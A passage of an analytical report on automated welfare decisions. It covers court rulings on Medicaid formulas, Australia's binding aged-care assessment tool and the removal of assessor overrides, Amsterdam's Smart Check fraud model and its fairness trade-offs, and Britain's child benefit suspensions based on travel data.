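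*Ledgerwood* ended the use of that formula, but on narrow grounds. The state could still adopt another formula if it consulted people first, because Griffen did not rule that 32 hours were too few for Dobbs or that a nurse must make the final decision. In 2019 it introduced a different assessment, with time standards for individual tasks. The lawsuit probably did more good by forcing officials to explain the software under questioning, which exposed faults that no nurse had been able to find.

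### The right to a reason and a hearing

American courts required agencies to explain their decisions long before agencies used such software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without first giving notice of the reasons and holding a hearing. The recipient must be able to present evidence and question opposing witnesses, and an impartial official must decide the case and state the reasons. The court required the hearing to come first because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while waiting for an appeal.

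Such a hearing is of little use if nobody there can explain how the agency reached its figure. That was the problem in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action over Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities. Idaho used a formula to set each person's annual care budget. When budgets fell and families asked why, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

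In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Idaho from cutting budgets without adequately explaining why. Once the plaintiffs could examine the formula, they found that its developers had thrown out about two thirds of their records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed in a settlement to replace it.

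Idaho needed a better formula to satisfy that ruling, whereas Arkansas could satisfy its own by consulting the public. The case also shows how a right to an explanation can help people who never appeal, since a reason given to one family may reveal a fault that affects everybody. But getting from the first unexplained budget to that ruling took several years and a team of lawyers.

### How Australia's tool sets a person's care

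Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services such as nursing and cleaning for older people who want to stay in their own homes. It uses the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as a rules-based algorithm. The tool's results have been binding since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect.

A trained assessor interviews the older person and enters answers about their physical, mental and social needs. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that an assessment can take up to three hours in a complex case and that about 24% of assessments take place by phone. The assessor can use 11 clinically validated tests, for example of memory or mobility. She can also type notes in her own words, but the algorithms do not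 use these notes.

One algorithm then decides whether the person qualifies for ongoing home support and at what funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of emails and briefing notes released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers in the calculation:

1. what the person can and cannot do unaided
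2. how well the help they already have meets their needs
3. "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which determines how long they wait for the money. Finally, an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to make the decision, checks the assessment and approves the result.

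The programme has eight funding levels for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget, and three short-term classifications for cases such as terminal illness, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level changes a person's annual funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

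Even if one algorithm assigns someone the right funding level, they may wait months for the money because the other gives them too low a priority. People in the urgent category always receive their full funding, while others may start on 60% of it, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). At the top level, 60% is about A$46,900. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

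### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early government guidance also promised an override. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

Many assessors seem to have learned of this at the last moment. An email for staff in the released papers, dated 31 October 2025, announced a new manual that would apply from the next day. Assessors could still override the tool's result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, but not to change the level of ongoing home support, for example from three to four.

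The override button stayed in the software, and assessors who used it were prompted for a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations that employed the assessors, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. According to a list of prepared answers, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

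The department said it had clear legal advice that the ban followed from the law. The act requires a delegate to classify people according to the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department read section 81-10 of those rules as allowing only the level the tool produced. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section does not mention overrides. He sits on the committee that examined the rules and said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would forbid overrides.

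Scarr's legal point is fairly weak, because a rule that determines the result leaves assessors no discretion, whether or not it mentions overrides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result. The complaint about scrutiny is more serious, because a committee reading a list of criteria would not easily realise that it was agreeing to end professional discretion over home care.

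At the April hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the delegate served if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate's decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately described the person, not to decide its outcome. The delegate is therefore legally responsible for a funding level that she may think is wrong. She has the kind of independent information that helped reviewers in Allegheny and Colorado, but unlike them she has no authority to override the algorithm.

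### The department's defence

Greg Pugh, another official, told the hearing that the old system had given people with similar needs very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of home-care package approvals were at the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60% were. Some people received more than they needed, and A$4 billion in unspent money built up in their accounts. Aged-care funding is limited, so an overly generous assessor in one town can leave less for people elsewhere.

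Some of that variation may arise because some areas have older or sicker residents, but a gap between 25% and 60% would be hard to explain by health alone. The government's advisory Council of Elders (2026) also acknowledged the inequities of the earlier arrangements. Ministers say the new system is faster and fairer, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, put the number of assessments in the first half of 2026 at about 250,000, according to Aged Care Insite.

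But a formula guarantees the same result only for people with the same answers. The Council of Elders said that inconsistent training of assessors had led to differing assessments. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department itself blames poor results on what assessors enter. If that is right, much of the old inconsistency may have moved from the final decision to the questionnaire, where it is harder to see. An assessor who thinks the result is too low also has a reason to change an answer, much as some Polish clerks worked around their profiling tool.

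As evidence that the tool works, the department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to change the funding algorithm. But according to the released papers, the 2023 trial was mainly meant to collect data for refining a classification system. Such a trial does not test whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level of care.

The department asked a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the data from the 22,002 trial assessments. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed any given test for depression or for either kind of incontinence. The firm thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking these tests. Tests of memory and thinking were also rare in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors to use them.

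Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the modelling, and it considered it outside its task to judge whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. It also advised running such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and understood that further testing would help determine how much responsibility people kept. The review therefore cannot support the decision to make the algorithm's results binding, though it does not show that the algorithm is inaccurate.

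According to the Hindustan Times article, researchers could produce stronger evidence by assessing many people, recording the services they received and finding out whether those services gave good results for people with different needs. The article finds no public sign that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from a given set of answers how much support a person would need. Experts can disagree about that, and each of the 11 tests has its own margin of error.

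### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people. Anderson published his report, with ten recommendations, on 26 October. According to Orange City Life, he found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably, and said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He added that the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

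He also said that the trials and consultations behind the department's figures had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The data still have some value, since many of the questions may be much the same. But assessors in the early trials could override the result, so the trials could not show what would happen to people once nobody could.

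Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The public still had no adequate explanation of how the tool turned answers into results, and no independent body monitored and audited the system.

One official had disputed that description a year earlier, in an email of 19 October 2025 about the first of those recommendations. The official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box model, but acknowledged that the published rules covered only the first two layers of the calculation and left out the equations for the compounding factors. Both descriptions are fair, because the method was simple enough for an expert to check but outsiders did not have the equations they would need. The department published information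 about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

The department had also failed to make assessment companies follow the quality controls in their contracts, and had not checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. These findings undermine the department's case more than any complaint about the formula, because Pugh had told senators that the tool was only as strong as the information entered into it.

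Anderson's main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Anderson said that many of the results people had questioned were inappropriate, but an error rate cannot be calculated from complaints. He wanted an independent clinical evaluation.

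Requests for review are the closest available measure, but they are difficult to interpret. Liao reports 989 requests in roughly the first seven months of the binding system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, which means the monthly rate rose about tenfold. Even so, if Rae's figure is typical, fewer than one assessment in 200 led to a request.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
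| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |
| All finalised requests | 606 |

Reviewers changed 22% of all finalised decisions, but 59% of the 224 they are known to have either changed or upheld. As with Michigan's appeals, the people who asked for a review probably had stronger cases than most, so neither figure applies to assessments in general. A reviewer has to apply the same rules as the delegate, so someone whose answers were entered wrongly has a good chance of a different result, but someone whose answers were right and whose illness the algorithm underrates has much less. Families have 28 days to ask for a review, but they often do not know how the tool scored them, so they may have trouble telling which of these happened.

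### The government's response

The government has made concessions in stages but has not restored the override. On 3 June 2026 it announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly rated their needs as less urgent than they were. In the winter it promised an escalation pathway for complex cases. Assessors can refer a result to the department and change the answers entered into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Anderson doubted that this was enough. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people with complaints, called the pathway sensible but wanted to know how people could appeal.

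On 16 October the government announced a strengthened review of certain decisions. This appears to be the review route for exceptional circumstances that should open in January 2027. The government has also ordered an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

A bill from the opposition, the Greens and Pocock would go further by letting qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite. It would also require decision notices to explain how the agency used the tool, and would allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since November 2025. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate had passed the bill by early July, although the governing Labor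 party opposed it. The House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, would also have to pass it.

In November 2026 a Senate committee recommended immediately changing the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Correcting a result then would help people sooner than reviewing it later, which matters in a programme for the very old and ill. More than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their funding, according to figures from earlier in the year. Shortages of money and staff would leave a queue under any method of assessment, so the algorithms were not the only cause of that wait.

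The outcome may also affect other programmes. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate budgets after a needs assessment, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports.

### What an override would cure, and what it would cost

An override works well when the formula is usually right and the assessor can see why this person is an exception. It works badly when the scoring is wrong for everyone. Suppose the algorithm places everybody with a certain illness one level too low, and a share *p* of assessors would notice and correct it. Then a share 1 − *p* of these people remain underfunded. The chance that two people with identical needs, seen by different assessors, end up on different levels is

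$$2p(1-p)$$

| Assessors who would correct the error | People still underfunded | Identical pairs treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| None (no override) | 100% | 0% |
| 1%, the share of profiles Polish clerks changed | 99% | 2% |
| 43%, the share of mistaken labels Allegheny workers rejected | 57% | 49% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

If reviewers were as alert as Allegheny's, most people would still get too little, and whether someone got the right level would depend largely on who assessed them. The override would still be worth having, because it would leave 43% of people better off and nobody worse off. But it would bring back the unfairness the department wanted to end, whereas correcting the scoring would help everyone at once. The change for motor neurone disease is a small example of a correction that does not depend on a sympathetic assessor.

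Suppose instead that the algorithm is right for 950 people in every 1,000 and wrong for 50, each for a different reason. If assessors corrected 43% of the errors, they would help about 21 people. They would also change some correct results, and if they did so for just over 2% of the 950, they would create as many errors as they removed. If the algorithm were wrong for 200 people in 1,000, assessors could wrongly change more than 10% of the correct results before the override did more harm than good. The case for an override therefore depends heavily on the algorithm's accuracy, which the Ombudsman did not test.

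Overrides would also cost money, particularly under the Senate bill, which would let assessors correct only results that are too low. Raising 10,000 people by one level would cost between A$53 million and A$200 million a year. If the budget were fixed, that money would come out of funding for the more than 106,000 people who were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026. The trade-off may be less severe now. Centre Alliance MP Rebekha Sharkie said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which Rae attributed to providers being slow to expand.

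The department could allow overrides and still limit inconsistency by requiring a written reason, having a second clinician check large changes and comparing how often different assessors depart from the tool. The software already prompts assessors for a reason. If many assessors gave the same one, such as a particular diagnosis, the department could correct the scoring, which would also help people whose assessors had accepted the result. Under a ban on overrides, the department loses most of this information.

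The independent review could run the current algorithm on the answers from the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which assessors carried out before the ban. It could then find the cases in which the assessor had chosen a different level from the algorithm, and check whose level came closer to the care the person later needed.

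## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Australia made its aged-care algorithm binding before anyone had published good evidence that its results were right. Amsterdam was more careful with Smart Check, a predictive model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Between 2019 and 2023 the city tested the model for bias, tried to correct the bias it found, consulted welfare recipients and ran a pilot on real applicants. It dropped the model when the pilot went badly. City staff wanted to avoid repeating the national childcare benefits scandal, so Smart Check is a good test of how much a technical fix can achieve when a government takes fairness seriously.

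The most detailed evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes its audit of the model. The city gave the newsroom the model and its code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the newsroom's tests and sent back the totals. The reporters had to trust these figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

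### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

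The last two steps below come from the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

1. Staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled according to whether the case had been worth investigating.
2. For each new application, the model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier welfare claims and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity.
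3. The model turned these features into a risk score and flagged every application above 0.56.
4. An enforcement official checked whether the flagged application really deserved an investigation.
5. If it did, another official investigated and advised a third, who made the decision.

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a kind of model that calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. In its simplest form, the risk score *r* comes from

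$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here each *x* is the value of a feature, each *f* is a curve fitted to the past cases, and *β*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. This design shows how much someone's assets, for example, raised their score. Officials in the childcare benefits scandal had no such information. But explaining the score cannot settle whether it is fair to count a feature against someone.

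### Four measures of fairness

The city also had to decide how to define equal treatment of groups. Lighthouse Reports compared four common measures, using the first version of the model. In the table, *TP* (true positives) is the number of flagged applications that deserved investigation, *FP* (false positives) is the number of flagged applications that did not, and *TN* (true negatives) is the number of applications that the model correctly did not flag.

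| Measure | What it tells you | Formula | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | How many of the flags are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group the model wrongly flags | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
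| False positive rate | How many of the people with nothing to investigate the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants less favorably. A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The false discovery rate, however, was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

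Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that wrongful investigations would fall on each group in proportion to its size. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and captured too little of the effect on vulnerable groups. That choice is reasonable, but a Dutch applicant could fairly object that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group.

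### Why the four measures conflict

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group with nothing to investigate, at least in the investigators' judgement. This was about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones, so about 60% and 47% were worth investigating.

Write *s* for the share of a group that the model flags, *q* for its false discovery rate and *p* for its true rate. Then

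$$\text{false positive share}=sq,\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{sq}{1-p}$$

If *s* and *q* are the same for both groups, the false positive share is the same too. But the false positive rate will then differ whenever *p* differs, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. This follows from the definitions, so it holds however the model is trained.

The city's preferred measure has the same problem. Suppose staff had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch one. Each group would then have had 137 wrongly flagged people per 1,000, but only about 403 per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 530 per 1,000 Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would therefore still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

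The algebra does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that the problem is like whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A more accurate model can be fairer on every measure at once. A perfect model would flag 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones, so the gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18 percentage points to 13 and the other three gaps would disappear. The trade-off is hard to avoid when a city cannot make its model more accurate and can only move errors from one group to another.

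### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

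Staff responded by *reweighting* the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not. They gave less weight to the other two combinations.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants in the data had deserved investigation, but only 400 of 1,000 Western ones. In a standard version of the technique, each of the 600 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the 400 as one and a quarter, so both groups have a weighted total of 500 cases that deserved investigation. The weights are swapped for the remaining cases, which also total 500 in each group. A model trained on these data is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of error. Staff need to know people's nationality to calculate the weights,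 but the finished model does not use it.

In testing, reweighting met the city's chosen measure of fairness by making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, a bias the city had not looked for, and reweighting made it worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, and that if staff corrected this, it might still be unfair to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Each narrower group contains fewer people, which makes bias harder to detect.

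### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It had passed its bias test, but it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The first model had the opposite biases. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number increased, and they were barely more likely than before to uncover a case worth investigating.

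The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is more convincing because the newsroom published the data and code behind it. Both accounts are weakened by the pilot's design. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications.

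The city may have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, warns that differences between groups are unreliable when the groups are small. She adds in her report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (Weerts 2026, in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*) that even a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of bias if the model had wrongly flagged more people.

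Overcorrection is another possible explanation. If the difference between nationalities was smaller among the 2023 applicants than in the old investigations, weights designed for the old difference would push the model too far the other way. But this does not readily explain the reversal between men and women, because staff reweighted the data only by nationality.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center article. The council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* incorrectly says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024. The newsroom's own methodology and the city's account both support the November 2023 date.

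### What the city could have repaired

The simplest fault was the threshold. The training data came from people whom caseworkers already suspected, so more than half of the cases had deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of the welfare population. A model trained mostly on suspicious cases will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7% of real applications do, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds that an application with a score of 0.56 really deserves investigation are

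$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096$$

That is a probability of about 9%, far below the 56% that the score appears to indicate. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation. This is the base-rate problem again, and staff could have corrected for it by raising the threshold, but they would then have missed more errors.

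Staff could also have improved the sample. Investigating a random selection of applications would have shown how common errors were in each group. This would have taken time and inconvenienced people who had given no cause for suspicion, but past investigations cannot show this because they contain little information about people whom caseworkers never suspected.

### What tuning could not settle

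Problems with the labels were harder to fix. The city admitted that staff had to judge subjectively whether a case was "worth investigating". The model would learn any prejudice in those judgements, and the fairness tests might not reveal it, because they used similar judgements as the measure of which flags were wrong.

Weerts gives an example from DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, where staff choosing students for home visits picked those with a non-European migration background six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. She also points out that it is impossible to tell from a dataset whether a difference between groups reflects prejudice or a real inequality. Reweighting would help to correct the higher true rate among non-Dutch applicants if it came from prejudiced investigators, but would make the model less accurate if the difference was real.

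Better definitions of what a model should predict can help. Weerts describes an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate their need for it. It underestimated the needs of patients of colour, because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Predicting a more relevant outcome, such as chronic conditions, reduced the disparity. This was a technical change, but somebody first had to understand why costs were misleading. A comparable change in Amsterdam might have been to separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, which people who struggle with Dutch may make more often.

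Even with perfect labels, the city would have had to decide whose wrongful investigations to reduce first. It chose to correct the disparity by nationality and did not correct those affecting men and parents. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought politicians should debate what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. But the council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after staff had worked on it for years. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission that reported on profiling in 2026, found that governments often present such methods as a technical choice without openly weighing whether they want profiling at all.

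### Back to the caseworkers

Before the pilot, Amsterdam took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers for bias as well as its model. It found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Overall, the caseworkers were less biased than the first version of the model, but until the pilot, the reweighted version looked fairer than the caseworkers.

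Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a standard caseworkers could not have met either. Weeks earlier, the city's executive had argued in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias was at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping the pilot meant choosing to return to a biased process.

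The pilot's poor performance was a better reason to stop. Smart Check was supposed to spare people needless investigations, but it had led to more investigations without finding errors much more reliably. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and some of his colleagues wanted about another year to improve the model. They could have raised the threshold and tested the model as they had in 2022, without consequences for applicants. That would have shown whether it was worth saving.

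The city has since taken some steps to address human bias. A 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, concedes that the city cannot eliminate bias because everybody has it. A second official checks every decision on a welfare application. The city also planned to carry out random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias was influencing enforcement. Such checks could provide the evidence that Smart Check's training data lacked. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

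### Opposing lessons

City officials disagreed about what went wrong. De Koning thought the model was promising and needed more time. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had wanted Smart Check to spare people unnecessary checks, told reporters that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. He thought the city might have started with a system that was too complicated.

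The city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and interest-group representatives that included welfare recipients, had opposed the project from the start. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that this did not justify analysing the personal data of everyone who applied. The city removed age and some other variables in response but went ahead with the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, did not see the discovery that caseworkers were biased as an argument for the model, because her group had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

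Other benefit recipients may share this distrust of AI. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between waiting for a human decision and getting a faster one from AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Recipients were more reluctant than others to choose AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when offered money for accurate guesses. Being able to appeal to a person increased trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical and involved AI making the whole decision, so they may overstate opposition to a tool like Smart Check, which only selected cases for officials to examine.

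Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with Deloitte. The forecast savings of €2.4 million a year would have covered that cost in about three months. But the forecast depended on the model being better than caseworkers at finding errors, and the pilot gave little sign that it was. IJmker and some of her colleagues wondered whether the city should have hired more people to talk to residents instead.

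Weerts does not reject such models altogether, and she thinks fairness measures can help find differences between groups but cannot establish whether a difference is unlawful. Dutch law can permit a practice that indirectly disadvantages a protected group if the practice has a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, and is proportionate, with no less harmful alternative. The share of false positives does not show whether a practice meets these conditions. The human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, therefore calls for collaboration across disciplines and continued monitoring in its guidance, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026).

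Weerts's main objection is to *naive optimisation*, in which developers add equality between groups as a constraint and let the computer find a way to satisfy it. Amsterdam, for example, could have equalised the false positive shares by wrongly flagging 177 Dutch applicants in every 1,000 instead of 137. The model would have passed the test without making any non-Dutch applicant better off. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts says a fraud model should be possible in some cases if a government does the work properly. She adds that, given the cost of doing so, preventing fraud may be more sensible.

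Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, questions whether it makes sense to look for fairness in the model at all. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including its officials, rules and appeals. Narayanan thinks statistical measures of fairness can be a useful warning, but that developers should not treat them as targets. He thinks these measures became popular partly because they turn a political argument about who should get what into a technical problem. Agencies resist explanations and appeals because these require staff, which reduces the savings that attracted the agencies to automation.

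Smart Check supports much of this argument. An equal false positive share would not have made investigations less intrusive or easier to challenge. It also could not have changed national welfare law, which, according to the city, treats every failure to report required information as fraud. But Amsterdam's measurements also revealed a bias among caseworkers that the city had not previously measured. Narayanan's approach still needs such measurements, and officials could not determine how many wrongful investigations are acceptable, or which groups should bear them, by examining the whole system alone.

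Narayanan suggests ways to make that choice more explicit. Researchers have estimated the harm of jail by asking people whether they would rather spend time there or become the victim of a particular crime. A city could ask residents how many needless home visits they would accept to prevent one wrongful payment, and use the answers to help set a threshold. Narayanan also cites work suggesting that governments can sometimes do more good by helping more people than by better predicting who needs help most. De Zwart proposed using the technology instead to find Amsterdammers who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

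## Britain's child benefit suspensions and Universal Credit reviews

In 2024, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), successfully piloted a scheme to find parents who had moved abroad but still drew child benefit. It dropped one of the main safeguards before expanding the scheme. Between August and October 2025, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 people, most of whom turned out to be entitled to them.

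Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can keep paying for years after a claimant has emigrated. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to find these people.

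### How the travel match worked

1. HMRC gave the Home Office, which runs border control, the names, birth dates and addresses of a random sample of 200,000 claimants.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and returned those who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed people who had died, no longer received the benefit or were already under enquiry.
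4. Experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a person had kept working in Britain, and removed those people too.
5. HMRC stopped the payments of everyone who was left and wrote to ask for proof of residence within a month.
6. Staff read the evidence and either restored the benefit or ended it. They ended it for anyone who did not reply.

The payroll search mattered because the travel records were poor evidence of where people lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records included people who cancelled at the last minute. They also left out journeys by ferry and train. A mother who flew from Belfast to Spain, came home through Dublin and drove across the Irish border would seem never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own.

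In the pilot, the payroll search removed 527 of 4,183 matches, or 13%. HMRC suspended the other 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about half in its other child benefit enquiries. HMRC took this result as support for suspending payments before making enquiries. But even in the pilot, 1,411 eligible people temporarily lost their payments. The 61% may also include people who still lived in Britain but never answered the letter, much as Michigan treated a failure to reply as fraud.

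### What changed in August 2025

HMRC had planned to use staff with compliance experience from the tax credits system, which was closing. When they were not available in time, it used temporary staff, decided that the payroll search was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Operational, analytical and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. Nobody formally assessed the risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

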